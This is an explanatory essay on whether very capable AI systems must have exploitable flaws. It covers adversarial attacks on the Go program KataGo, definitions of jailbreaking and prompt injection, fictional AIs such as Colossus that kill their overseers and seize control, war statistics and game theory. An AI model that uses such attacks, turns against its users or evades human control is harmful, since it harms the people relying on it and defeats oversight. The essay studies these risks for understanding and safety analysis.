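# Must highly capable AI systems have exploitable weaknesses?

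## What counts as an exploitable weakness

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reject the common expectation that a very capable AI system would have some flaw that its human opponents could use against it. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is about superintelligence, meaning a system much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In its online supplement, they answer the question *Won't we be able to exploit the AI's critical weakness?* with "No." They call it "Hollywood logic" to suppose that a superintelligence must have a critical flaw, such as a lack of creativity or an inability to understand love. Such a flaw may make a satisfying twist in a film, but they see nothing like it in real AI systems.

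A well-known result seems to contradict them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, even though amateurs could beat their program.

The question combines three different claims, so Yudkowsky and Soares can be right about superintelligence while Wang and colleagues are right about KataGo. The compensation claim is that strength must come with a balancing flaw, so an AI that is superb at calculation must lack something else as a result. The more modest persistence claim is that some usable flaws remain as a system grows more capable, whether or not they are related to its strengths. The immunity claim is that a sufficiently capable system has no flaws left that humans could find and use.

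Yudkowsky and Soares reject the compensation claim in a companion entry, *Won't machines be fundamentally uncreative, or otherwise fatally flawed?*, where they deny that machines need "some fatal flaw that balances them out". Their "No" also commits them to the immunity claim, at least for a superintelligence. The Go result doesn't conflict with either position, because it supports the persistence claim only for one program that can do nothing except play Go.

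The short answer argues only that a highly capable system need not have a flaw. Such a system may still have one, so the immunity claim needs its own argument. The remark about real AI systems also holds only if it means that nobody has found a flaw that is a tradeoff for an AI's strength. The Go result does not contradict that narrow claim, but KataGo is a counterexample to the broader claim that strong AI systems do not have surprising and usable flaws.

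### How AI systems learn, and how they fail

Nearly all the systems at issue are neural networks, which are programs made of layers of simple connected units, loosely inspired by brain cells. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. An algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights during training. Developers feed the network a very large number of examples, and when it makes mistakes the algorithm adjusts the weights so that it does better. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that in a network that processes images, the early layers may come to detect edges and the deeper ones to combine edges into faces. Programmers don't put those features there, which is one reason why, as the report also points out, even the developers often find it hard to predict what a model will do.

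A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text so that it can write, translate or summarise. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. Further training, in which people rate the model's answers, teaches it to be helpful and to refuse some requests. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal with little human oversight by taking actions such as browsing the web, creating files or handing tasks to other agents. Today's agents usually have a language model at their centre.

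Training tends to improve average-case performance, which is how well a system does on ordinary inputs. Worst-case performance is how well it does on inputs someone has chosen to make it fail, and robustness is good worst-case performance. The gap between average-case and worst-case performance can be very large. David Wu, who first developed KataGo, said in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024) that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

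An adversarial input is one that someone has designed to make a system fail. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, mentions altered images that led vision systems to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. Early researchers in this field studied well-defined problems, such as how to make an image classifier err while changing no pixel by more than 8 parts in 255. Even on these problems, they struggled to find robust defences or to explain fully why the vulnerability exists, according to *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025).

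Language models can be exploited through jailbreaking and prompt injection. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and add filters that block dangerous inputs and outputs. A user who words a request to get around these safeguards is jailbreaking the model. Prompt injection usually involves a third party, who places text in a web page or email that an AI agent will read while working, hoping to make the agent act against its user's wishes. The attack can work because the model receives trusted instructions and untrusted material as one input.

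### Four questions about a weakness

In the loosest sense, a weakness is any situation in which a system does worse, by its own aims, than it could have. Every system that acts in a complicated world has such weaknesses. Wang and colleagues could say in advance that KataGo "must have weak spots", because no computer can work out perfect play in a game as complex as Go. They could not know whether the weak spots would be easy to find.

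An exploitable weakness is a flaw that a given opponent can find and use repeatedly, with the resources they have, to make the system less successful at its own aims. Whether a flaw qualifies depends on the opponent, their access to the system, the resources the exploit requires, and how often it works before someone fixes the flaw.

A chess master might reliably misplay a rare opening that she has never studied. This barely affects her results over a year of tournaments, because almost nobody plays it. Most opponents do not know about the gap and would waste the advantage if they happened to play the opening. A strong rival with a database of her games might notice it, and a training partner who has played her a thousand times in private almost certainly would. Searching the games takes weeks, so a title challenger will do it but a club player will not. After one or two painful losses, the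 master studies the opening and eliminates the weakness.

A rival who simply plays better chess than the master has not exploited anything. To tell the two cases apart, Wang and colleagues look for a circle of results: the attacker beats the master, the master beats some third player, and the third player beats the attacker. A circle like that suggests that the attacker is winning through a specific weakness. (Game theorists measure how much the best possible opponent could gain against a fixed strategy, and call the quantity exploitability.)

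The same four questions apply to AI systems, and the answers vary. Whether a model is exploitable depends, for example, on who is attacking it. According to AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?*, ordinary users are now far less likely to get round the safeguards on models that companies host and people access remotely, but determined attackers with deep technical expertise still can.

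The attacker's access matters at least as much. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks partly by what the attacker can access and knows. Some attackers can only query a finished model, while others control some of its training data or its weights. In the main Go experiments, the researchers could not see KataGo's weights, but they had two advantages. They could run its network on any position, and the network did not change while they practised against it. People facing a hostile superintelligence might have no copy to practise on, and the original might be learning in the meantime.

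The effort needed to exploit a weakness can be measured. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) use three measures of robustness in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*: how much computing power it takes to train an attacker that wins, whether an attacker can push the system into game-losing blunders that a human would not commit, and whether the system can efficiently overcome its vulnerabilities when it runs with more computing power. They chose these measures to suit AI agents in general as well as Go programs. The measures can give different results, since a flaw that looks absurd to humans may still take a great deal of computing power to find.

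An attack's success rate depends heavily on how many tries the attacker gets. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* puts the success rate of prompt injection at about 50% when attackers have ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed roughly 7% of the time. Both figures would describe the same system, and which one matters depends on whether anything stops the attacker after the first failure.

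The chess master may be a misleading comparison when it comes to repairing weaknesses. She studies the opening and understands it, including small variations. The usual remedy for an AI system is adversarial training, in which developers train it on examples of attacks so that it learns to withstand them. Developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, and Bengio and colleagues describe the result as a game of cat and mouse in which attackers keep finding new ways in. Tseng and colleagues found that a repaired Go program could lose to a slight variant of the attack it had learned to resist. Whether a weakness is exploitable therefore depends partly on whether a repair removes the whole family of mistakes or only the instance that somebody found.

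### Ability and aims

The definition above measures a system's losses by the system's own aims, so it excludes much of what people mean when they say an AI would be flawed. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a system's capabilities, which are what it can do and how competently, from its alignment, which is its propensity to use those capabilities in line with human intentions and values. A flaw in ability is a shortfall in capabilities, and a flaw in aims is a shortfall in alignment.

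A system may understand what people want and not care. A good confidence trickster, for example, understands his victims better than their friends do. His indifference to them is a moral failing, but they cannot use it to beat him, because it does not make him any worse at taking their money. An opponent might set a trap for a system that could not understand love, since that would be a flaw in its ability. If the system understands love but is indifferent to it, the flaw is in its aims, and on its own does not give an opponent a way to beat it.

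People easily confuse understanding humans with sympathising with them. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, Yudkowsky and Soares warn against thinking about AI as if it were human and against thinking about it as a "mere machine". Either habit can cause this confusion. Someone who pictures AI as human may assume that it will sympathise with people if it understands them, and someone who pictures a machine may assume that it cannot understand people because it has no sympathy.

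The distinction also affects what we can infer from attacks on language models. If an agent aims to serve its user and a prompt injection turns it against that user, the agent has failed by its own aims, so this is an exploited weakness in the full sense, and a flaw in ability. Jailbreaking is less clear. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish attacks that make a system perform badly at its intended objectives from attacks that get around the owner's restrictions on its use. A jailbreak defeats the developer's purposes, but it makes the model do worse by its own aims only if refusing was one of them, which is hard to establish for present models. A high rate of successful jailbreaks is therefore good evidence that developers cannot yet make safeguards hold, but weaker evidence that people could outwit an AI that was working against them.

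### What evidence would bear on each claim

The compensation claim needs a mechanism, or at least a regular pattern in which stronger systems have matching weaknesses because they are strong. A single flaw in a single strong system is not enough. It also matters whether weaker systems of the same type have the flaw, since later strength cannot have caused a flaw that was there all along. The closest candidate for a mechanism in the technical literature is a trade-off, found in many domains, between accuracy on ordinary inputs and accuracy on adversarial ones. Tseng and colleagues say that Go has no fundamental trade-off of this kind, which makes KataGo's flaw a poor example of a weakness caused by strength. Even where the trade-off exists, losing some percentage points of accuracy is much less serious than having a fatal flaw.

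Useful evidence on the persistence claim would come from repeated tests in which attackers with similar skill, access and budgets target a series of increasingly capable systems. AI safety researchers have often assumed that robustness would arise naturally as systems improved. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems*, an essay from the research organisation FAR AI, describes the rival possibility that worst-case performance will keep lagging behind average-case capability. Bengio and colleagues report that the success rate of attacks on safeguards has been falling but is still relatively high. This finding is consistent with both a flaw that will eventually disappear and a permanent lag.

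Stephen Casper has proposed a version of the persistence claim that extends to superintelligence. His Achilles heel hypothesis, from *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper 2020), is that a highly successful agent can stably keep a decision-making flaw that shows only in rare adversarial situations. He says the hypothesis would be refuted if someone showed that AI systems at or above the human level could rarely or never be built with such flaws. The hypothesis is only that such flaws are possible, including ones that designers put in on purpose, so its truth would not show that any particular system had one.

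The immunity claim is the hardest to test because nobody has a superintelligence to attack. It allows a system to have flaws, provided humans lack the ability or resources to find, reach and use them. One repeatable human success against such a system would refute the claim for that system, but a long run of failures would support it only weakly, since the next attacker might look somewhere new. For now the evidence is indirect. It includes proofs that some games allow a strategy no opponent can exploit, trends in the effort needed to find flaws as systems improve, and arguments about relative efficiency, the property of making no mistake that a given observer could predict in advance. The Go result does not settle the matter. Huan Zhang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, concluded from it that people do not fully understand the systems they build, though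 he told Scientific American that it might superficially suggest that humans will keep important cognitive advantages over AI for some time.

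## Fatal flaws in fiction and the idea that strength must be paid for

The idea that great strength must come with a weakness is familiar from films and television, where a machine that outclasses people in most respects often has one flaw that lets the humans win. Writers choose different flaws, each based on a different assumption about how machines work.

In "I, Mudd", a 1967 episode of *Star Trek*, androids coordinated by one named Norman hold a starship's crew captive. Captain Kirk tells Norman that everything the swindler Harry Mudd says is a lie. Mudd then tells Norman that he is lying. If the statement is true it must be false, and if it is false it must be true, so Norman cannot settle the question and shuts down. The scene assumes that a machine must decide whether every sentence it hears is true or false and cannot give up. A badly written program could have this defect and loop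 forever, but programmers guard against it by limiting how long a calculation may run. A present-day chatbot given the same puzzle discusses it without shutting down.

In another *Star Trek* episode, "Charlie X" (1966), which Yudkowsky and Soares cite in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Mr. Spock loses a game of three-dimensional chess to Kirk and criticises Kirk's inspired play as illogical. Spock is an alien, but he plays the part of the calculating machine. However, a winning move wins for a reason, and a player who analysed the position well enough would find that reason. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, a queen sacrifice that gains nothing is just a bad move. Strange play did beat KataGo, but moves that were merely odd would have lost; the winning ones came from a program that had trained at length to find positions KataGo misjudged.

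Other fictional machines are supposed to be brilliant but make foolish plans. In *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015), an AI given the task of bringing about world peace decides to exterminate life on Earth. It uses rockets to lift a city so that it can drop it like a meteor, and it guards the city with flying robots that the heroes can defeat by punching. In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, another entry in the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest testing such plots by asking whether a dangerously smart AI would miss a better plan that much of the audience can see. In December 2024 they asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether Ultron had more effective options, and it produced a long list. GPT-4o is not superintelligent, so Ultron's poor planning is not a flaw that comes with great intelligence.

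In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the American government puts a computer with none of these weaknesses in control of its nuclear missiles. The computer discovers a Soviet counterpart and demands a link to it. When the two governments cut the link, it launches missiles until they restore it. Its makers try to overload it, a method close to Kirk's, and it has the people responsible shot. They try to disarm its missiles under cover of routine maintenance, but it notices and detonates warheads in their silos. At the end of the film it rules the world. *Colossus* shows that the flaw is a writer's choice and that a coherent story can do without one, though it is no better as evidence than *Star Trek*.

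Most writers include a fatal flaw because it makes the plot easier. A villain who predicts accurately and picks strategies that work leaves the heroes very little to do. Yudkowsky and Soares say Hollywood has no standard concept of such a character, who would rule out the "idiot plots" that depend on somebody behaving stupidly at a convenient moment. Screenwriters instead signal intelligence with fancy vocabulary or memorised facts, and they often make the clever character bad at romance, which reflects the idea that strength must come with a weakness.

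In *Hollywood Totally Lied to Us About AI*, the novelist and critic John Scalzi disagrees that film AIs were dimwitted. He argues that writers based them on the monsters of literature and fable because they had no other model for an artificial mind. He compares the Terminator, which cannot depart from its mission, to a golem, and the machines of *The Matrix*, which feed on people, to vampires. Scalzi doesn't discuss weaknesses, but his account suggests where some of them may come from. Monsters in folklore can usually be killed in some particular way, and writers who base an AI on a monster may give it a similar weakness.

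### Whether a story can count as evidence

Yudkowsky objected to arguments from films long before he wrote the book with Soares. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he complains that more than half the time he brings up advanced AI, the first response is to mention *Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots.

Yudkowsky begins with the difference between storytelling and forecasting. Even a diligent science fiction writer has to entertain, so some outcomes appear in fiction far more often than their likelihood justifies. He argues that readers can't fix this just by correcting for the bias, for instance by discounting happy endings, because a novelist can't express uncertainty in a story. A forecaster can give one outcome a 30% chance and another 20%, but a novelist has to pick one outcome at every turn, down to the colour of a character's earrings.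 People then refer to all these details by a short label, as if they were a single claim. If a story depends on ten independent details that are each 80% likely, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%.

A very specific scenario needs a lot of evidence before it deserves attention. Yudkowsky calls the *Matrix* scenario a "100-bit proposition", though the figure is only illustrative. Each bit of evidence halves the number of equally likely possibilities, so it takes 100 bits to single this one out. After 98 bits, only four candidates remain, and two more bits would settle the matter. Someone who opens the discussion by asking whether AI will put people in capsules has therefore skipped nearly all the evidence needed to get that far.

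Yudkowsky's last argument is that viewers remember films they don't believe, and treat them as if they had happened on some other planet. Nobody hid in a fallout shelter on the date *Terminator* gave for its nuclear war, but viewers still treat the film as evidence of a kind. Similarly, after seeing three examples of the Borg, the cold half-machine people of *Star Trek*, a viewer forms a category and expects real people with brain implants to fit it. Yudkowsky admits that he once made this mistake in a discussion of brain-computer interfaces, when he defended a character from a Vernor Vinge novel by protesting that the man had lost most of his hardware, and then realised that the man didn't exist.

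This last step bears most directly on the compensation claim. A viewer who has watched Kirk talk several computers into destroying themselves has never seen a real computer fail that way, but machines with fatal flaws still come to mind more easily than machines without them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already described a similar effect, called good-story bias, in *Existential Risks* (2002). He asks the reader to suppose that people's sense of which futures are realistic comes partly from films, television and novels. Because these favour scenarios that make good stories, and familiar scenarios seem more real, people would overestimate the chance of entertaining scenarios and dismiss dull ones as far-fetched. A film in which humankind goes extinct without warning wouldn't be much fun to watch, he says, but that outcome may be much more probable than heroes repelling an invasion of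 robot warriors. He concludes that anyone who accepts these premises should put more credence in boring hypotheses and less in dramatic ones.

The argument depends on its starting supposition, and Bostrom says that the empirical data on how people misjudge risks were ambiguous. He adds that even firm evidence of bias about personal risks would not transfer easily to the risk of extinction. Correcting for good-story bias also doesn't favour Yudkowsky and Soares as clearly as it may seem to. It counts against the last-minute discovery of a fatal flaw, but a future in which AI systems turn out to be useful and fairly manageable would make an even duller film than sudden extinction, so the bias would lead people to underestimate the chance of that future too.

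One reply to both arguments is that fiction can work as a thought experiment. Galileo imagined tying a light stone to a heavy one to show that something was wrong with the view that heavier things fall faster. On that view, the light stone should slow the heavy one down, yet the pair should fall faster than either stone alone because it is heavier. The imagined case is persuasive because the reader can check each step. In "I, Mudd", however, the crucial step is the android's breakdown, which happens only because the scriptwriter wrote it that way. A story can still draw attention to a mechanism that someone could then look for in real systems. Kirk's paradox raises a fair question about how programs handle contradictions, but answering it requires studying real programs.

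A second reply, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of arguing by parable themselves. It says that nearly every chapter of their book either opens with an allegory or is a fictional story, and that one of the book's three parts consists entirely of a story about an AI called Sable. The chapter with the main argument devotes roughly 800 words to a conversation between two aliens and over 1,400 to an invented AI company, and cites almost no experiments. Barnett and colleagues object in particular to a comparison between AI systems and dragons that people try to enslave, because dragons don't exist and so nobody knows whether the speed at which they grow up affects how safe they can be.

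A reader who commented on Barnett and colleagues' essay replied that a lack of empirical evidence does not rebut a claim that certain risks follow logically from what a future system would be. That is fair, but it defends only the parables that have an argument behind them. The charge is also mainly about a different question, whether AI systems will have aims that people would not want. Still, it does mean that Yudkowsky and Soares cannot dismiss a fictional machine's flaw for being fictional and then use an invented story to support the claim that AI would not have such a flaw.

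A belief held for bad reasons can also be true. Someone might expect a superintelligence to have a fatal flaw purely because of *Star Trek* and turn out to be right. If the critique of fiction succeeds, it removes one source of support for the compensation claim, which then needs support from elsewhere.

### The dodo parable and wars between unequal sides

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that the dodos of Mauritius had a film industry and made films about the human invasion of their island. In these films, the humans have some disadvantage that makes up for their guns and steel. Perhaps their big brains cause so much existential angst that they freeze in despair, and the dodos peck them to death. Dodos might find that satisfying. In reality, human brains may have drawbacks, but none that offset the humans' advantages in a fight with dodos.

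This parable is less open to the dragon objection, because humans and dodos both existed and the dodos did die out; only the films are invented. It is still a single case, chosen because it was so one-sided. Yudkowsky and Soares add a broader claim about human wars, that an army with machine guns usually beats an army without them. They say the exceptions are rare but popular because they make better stories. They predict the same for AI systems that could copy themselves thousands of times and think ten thousand times as fast as a person.

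In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2005), the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft examined 200 wars fought between 1800 and 2003 in which one side was far more powerful, and found that the weak side won 28.5% of them. He measured power by multiplying a side's armed forces by its population. He halved the strong side's figure to allow for commitments elsewhere, and counted a war only if that figure was still at least five times the weak side's. The weak side's share of victories rose over time, from 11.8% in 1800–49 to 20.5% in 1850–99, 34.9% in 1900–49 and 51.2% in 1950–99.

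An earlier article by Arreguín-Toft (2001), also called *How the Weak Win Wars*, explains that he coded stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the strong side, so a "win" for the weak side in these figures may just mean that it had not lost. The data also leaves out disputes in which the weaker side gave in without fighting, which is probably what happens in many of the most lopsided ones. His measure of power doesn't include weapons, so the figures don't directly test the remark about machine guns. Still, the weak side won more than a quarter of these wars by his count, which is too often to call rare.

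Arreguín-Toft attributes the weak side's victories to strategy. A direct approach tries to destroy the enemy's capacity to fight, as in a conventional invasion or a conventional defence against one. An indirect approach, such as guerrilla warfare, tries to destroy the enemy's will to fight. The strong side won 76% of the time when both sides took the same approach, but the weak side won 63% of the time when they took opposite approaches. Opposite-approach wars also lasted longer, at 4.86 years on average against 2.69, and Arreguín-Toft thinks the delay defeats the strong side because its leaders expected a quick victory and pressure at home to end the war grows as losses mount.

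Opposite-approach wars rose from 5.9% of the total in the first half-century to 22.2% after 1950, but this can explain only part of the trend. If the weak side had won 24% of same-approach wars and 63% of opposite-approach wars in every period, this shift would have raised its overall share of victories only from about 26% to about 33%. Its share actually rose from about 12% to 51%.

Other scholars put more weight on will and the losses each side will bear. Andrew Mack argued in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975) that a great power fighting a small nation weighs the war against its other goals because its survival is not at stake, while the small nation has everything at stake and will bear more. Arreguín-Toft objects that strong states sometimes convince themselves that a distant war is vital, as the United States did in Vietnam, and that a constant difference in stakes cannot explain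 why the weak have won more often over time. But he accepts that Mack's political mechanism operates once a war drags on.

Patricia Sullivan's *War Aims and War Outcomes* (2007) looks at what the strong side is trying to achieve. She analysed all 122 wars and interventions since the Second World War in which the United States, the Soviet Union or Russia, China, Britain or France fought a weaker adversary, and found that the powerful state failed in 39% of them (University of Georgia, *Study finds that weaker nations prevail in 39 percent of military conflicts*). The most important factor was whether the powerful state could reach its goal by force alone, such as driving an army out of Kuwait, or needed the other side's cooperation, such as getting the population of Iraq to support a new government. Interventions of the first type succeeded 75% of the time and lasted 15 months on average,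 while those that depended on cooperation succeeded less than half the time and lasted 36 months (Scholars Strategy Network, *Patricia L. Sullivan*). Strong states often lost because they decided that victory was not worth what it would take.

None of these explanations involves a flaw that strength itself produces in a state's ability to fight. Mack's comes closest, since he argues that the more powerful side cares less because it is more powerful. But a state that gives up a war because winning is no longer worth the losses may be acting sensibly by its own aims. In that case, the weak side has increased the losses rather than exploited a mistake. Guerrilla warfare also relies on some restraint in the enemy. Arreguín-Toft's theory predicts that the strong side should win when it abandons restraint and attacks the civilians who shelter the guerrillas, and he gives Russia's nineteenth-century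 conquest of the Caucasus as an example.

The comparison with AI therefore depends on what the AI wants and needs. An AI that relied on people to run its power stations would need their compliance, and they could refuse or work slowly, as an occupied population can. An AI that needed nothing from people and did not care what happened to them would be like the sailors on Mauritius, who did not need the dodos' cooperation. We cannot tell from the war data which case is more likely. The data also come from wars between humans, in which the side with fewer soldiers could think as well as its opponent and sometimes better. In a conflict with a superintelligence, the weaker side could not match its opponent's thinking.

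### Why people expect strengths and weaknesses to balance

Experiments on how people judge one another suggest why the compensation claim feels natural even to someone who has never seen *Star Trek*. Most judgments of people and groups involve two dimensions, which psychologists call competence (ability and effectiveness) and warmth (friendliness and concern for others).

Judd, James-Hawkins and colleagues (2005), in *Fundamental dimensions of social judgment*, ran four studies in which they changed how warm or competent a target appeared and measured how people rated it on the other dimension. In a typical design, participants read about the behaviour of members of two unfamiliar groups. The descriptions made one group look more competent and left both ambiguous on warmth, yet participants tended to rate the more competent group as colder. Kervyn, Judd and Yzerbyt, in *You want to appear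 competent? Be mean!*, describe the same effect in reverse, where negative information about a group on one dimension can improve its rating on the other.

The trade-off appears when people think about whole groups, and they tend to exempt their own. As In-Mind's *Social Judgment* explains, people who judge a single individual usually do the opposite and assume that a warm person is also competent, which is known as the halo effect. Judd and colleagues also had participants judge pairs of individuals, which suggests that comparison plays a part. Someone who asks how machines differ from humans is comparing a group with their own, so they may make the same trade-off. However, the participants were judging people, and it is a guess that they would judge machines in the same way.

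Aaron Kay and John Jost (2003) studied why such balanced portraits appeal to people. In their first experiment, participants read about someone who was poor or rich and also happy or unhappy. Those who read about a poor but happy person, or a rich but unhappy one, then judged their society to be fairer than those who read about someone rich and happy or poor and unhappy. The second experiment had the same result with portraits of people who were poor but honest or rich but dishonest. In the third and fourth, participants who had read unbalanced portraits recognised words related to justice more quickly than neutral words, which Kay and Jost took as a sign that the portraits had made them concerned about fairness. If people like the world to be fair, they would be uncomfortable imagining a machine with every advantage and no weakness, and a fatal flaw would make the machine seem fairer.

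Participants judged one group colder although nothing they were told indicated coldness, so their ratings reflect their own perceptions and are no evidence that competent groups really are colder. Even if a machine really were cold, that would only be a flaw in its aims and would not make it less capable. The claim that machines cannot understand love owes much of its appeal to treating coldness as a kind of incompetence.

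Selection can also make unrelated abilities look like a trade-off. Suppose that applicants to a college have scores from 1 to 10 in mathematics and in writing, that the two scores are unrelated, and that the college admits anyone whose total is at least 15. A student with 10 in mathematics can get in with any writing score from 5 up, so admitted students with that score will average about 7.5 in writing. A student with 5 in mathematics needs a 10 in writing. Among admitted students, the better mathematicians therefore tend to be worse writers, even though being good at mathematics doesn't make anyone worse at writing. People mostly meet experts, celebrities and colleagues after some selection of this sort, and can easily come to believe that strength in one area causes weakness in another.

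### Whether abilities really trade off

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which is the opposite of what we would expect if strength in one mental task usually meant weakness in others. Charles Spearman reported this pattern in schoolchildren's performance across subjects in 1904, and psychologists have since found it in large numbers of test batteries. For example, people with above-average vocabularies are on average also better at mental arithmetic and at puzzles with shapes. A single general factor typically accounts for roughly 40 to 50% of the differences between people across a varied set of tests.

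The correlations are positive but far from perfect, which partly explains why geniuses seem lopsided. If two abilities have a correlation of 0.5, someone three standard deviations above average in the first will, on average, be one and a half above average in the second. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread, and only about one person in 740 is at least three above the mean.) That person is much weaker at the second ability than at the first, but still better at it than about 93% of people. Friends may call the gap a weakness, but most rivals couldn't exploit it.

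Language models show a similar pattern. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto, 2024) compared about a hundred publicly available models on standard benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. One underlying dimension accounted for about 80% of the variation between models. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a comparable analysis by the research group Epoch AI in 2025, also found that the largest dimension was general capability. The second largest separated models that were good at long tasks with tools but weaker at vision and mathematics from models with the opposite profile. Epoch AI jokingly named this second dimension "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models were at one end of it.

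That smaller dimension is the closest thing to a compensating flaw in this evidence, but the resemblance is weak. It probably reflects what each company chose to train for, since effort put into one kind of task leaves less for another. This trade-off applies when resources are fixed. A later model with more computing power and better methods can improve at both kinds of task at once, and the size of the general dimension shows that models usually do.

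Benchmark correlations cannot rule out every kind of compensating flaw. Nearly all of these tests measure average-case performance, so a model with high scores could still perform poorly in the worst case. The general dimension also combines old and new models, and small and large ones, so it is weak evidence about whether two equally advanced models have matching gaps. It is, however, evidence against the version of the claim found in films, where a machine that is superb at calculation must be poor at some other ordinary mental task. The trade-off between accuracy and robustness is a separate, more technical matter.

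### What the no-free-lunch theorems imply

In one family of mathematical results, strengths do have to be offset by weaknesses. David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known version in 1997, in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. They studied search methods, which try out candidate solutions to a problem and look for one with a high score. They proved that any two such methods perform equally well on average over all possible problems, so a method that does better than another on some problems must do correspondingly worse on the rest.

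In symbols, for any two methods a₁ and a₂,

Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂),

where the sum on each side runs over every possible problem f. A problem here is any way of assigning scores to a finite set of candidates, m is the number of different candidates the method has tried, and d is the list of scores it has seen. Each side adds up the chances of seeing that particular list. Since the two totals are equal for every list, no measure of success that depends only on the scores can favour one method over the other across the whole collection of problems.

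Wolpert had proved similar results for learning from examples, and a small case shows why they hold. A program sees three digits, each 0 or 1, and has to guess a fourth. Whatever the first three digits are, the guess will match one of the two possible fourth digits. Every guessing rule, whether it follows patterns in the digits or goes against them, is therefore right for exactly eight of the sixteen possible four-digit sequences.

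The pattern-seeking rule gets all four sequences that keep repeating or keep alternating (0000, 1111, 0101 and 1010) right, and the contrary rule gets none. The contrary rule makes up the difference on 0001, 1110, 0100 and 1011, where a pattern holds for three digits and then breaks. On the other eight sequences, each rule is right half the time. So in this example strength does come with an equal weakness, because the pattern-seeking rule fails when a regularity stops just as the program starts to rely on it.

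The theorems give equal weight to every possible problem, and nearly all possible problems have no structure. The problems that matter in practice come from a world with regularities, where unsupported objects fall and most words keep their meanings from one day to the next. A system can be better than people at all of these problems if the failures that offset this are on problems that never come up. People rely on regularities too, so they would have no advantage over the system on problems without structure. The theorems would also apply to human brains, considered as learning methods, but nobody concludes from this that every expert surgeon has a fatal flaw.

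An opponent who knows a program's rule and controls the fourth digit can make the program wrong every time. He can do this to a poor predictor as easily as to a good one, because his advantage comes from what he knows and controls. Contests between players also fall partly outside the original result. In *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* (2005), Wolpert and Macready studied self-play, in which players train against one another to produce a champion that faces outside opponents. They showed that some methods do better than others there, even on average over all possible problems.

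## Games in which a player can have no exploitable weakness

The no-free-lunch theorems average over every possible problem. With game theory, one can instead ask whether every player of a single game with fixed rules must have a weakness. A 1928 proof shows that the answer is no for a large class of games.

### Strategies, best responses and exploitability

In game theory, a strategy is a complete plan for what a player will do in every situation. A pure strategy specifies one action for each situation, while a mixed strategy chooses among actions at random with set probabilities. A best response to a strategy is one that earns the most against it on average. In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses.

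The value of a zero-sum game is the average payoff that a player gets when both sides play optimally. Exploitability is the amount by which the best possible opponent can beat that figure:

E(x) = max_y u(x, y) − v.

Here x is the fixed strategy, u(x, y) is the opponent's average payoff from playing y against it, and v is the opponent's average payoff under optimal play by both sides. Subtracting v matters because the rules may favour one side, and a player who loses only for that reason has made no mistake.

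In rock-paper-scissors, let a win score 1 point, a loss −1 and a draw 0. The rules are the same for both players, so the value of the game is zero. Suppose one player chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and draws a quarter, gaining an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 points a round. Always playing rock would break even, and always playing scissors would lose an average of 0.25 points a round. Paper is therefore the best response, and the exploitability of the first player's strategy is 0.25.

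Against someone who chooses each option a third of the time, every choice wins, draws and loses equally often, so nothing gains anything and the exploitability is zero. This remains true if the opponent knows the probabilities, has watched a million earlier rounds and is far more intelligent. A child who picks by rolling a die will break even on average against any opponent who can't predict the die. (People who choose without a die usually fall into patterns, and language models also tend to choose predictably in such games.)

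The opponent who always plays paper has become very exploitable in turn, because someone who switches to scissors will win every round.

### The minimax theorem

The French mathematician Émile Borel, who studied games in the 1920s, suspected that rock-paper-scissors was a special case. According to Kjeldsen's *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* (2001), Borel worked out that in symmetric games with three or five pure strategies, a player can always find a mixture that protects against loss on average. He thought the same was probably true for seven but expected it to be false for larger numbers, and he wrote several times about the advantage of being the better psychologist. Had he been right, every player of a sufficiently complicated game would have had a weakness that a shrewd enough opponent could exploit. By 1926 he had found no proof and was treating the question as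 open.

John von Neumann settled it two years later. The minimax theorem, which von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the Theory of Parlour Games"), proved, covers every zero-sum game between two players who each have a finite number of pure strategies. In the notation above, with mixed strategies allowed, it says that

max_y min_x u(x, y) = min_x max_y u(x, y) = v.

On the left, the opponent reveals a strategy first and the player replies with whatever hurts the opponent most. On the right, the player reveals first and the opponent replies. Revealing first is normally a handicap. In rock-paper-scissors with only pure strategies, the opponent gets −1 when revealing first and +1 when replying. If both sides can instead reveal the probability of playing each move, both expected payoffs become zero and the handicap disappears.

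The right-hand side also shows why an optimal player has no weakness. It guarantees that there is a strategy x* against which the opponent's best reply earns only v, so the exploitability of x* is v − v = 0. Kjeldsen points out that when one side plays such a strategy, it doesn't matter who is the better psychologist, because the result doesn't get worse for that side even if the opponent discovers the strategy.

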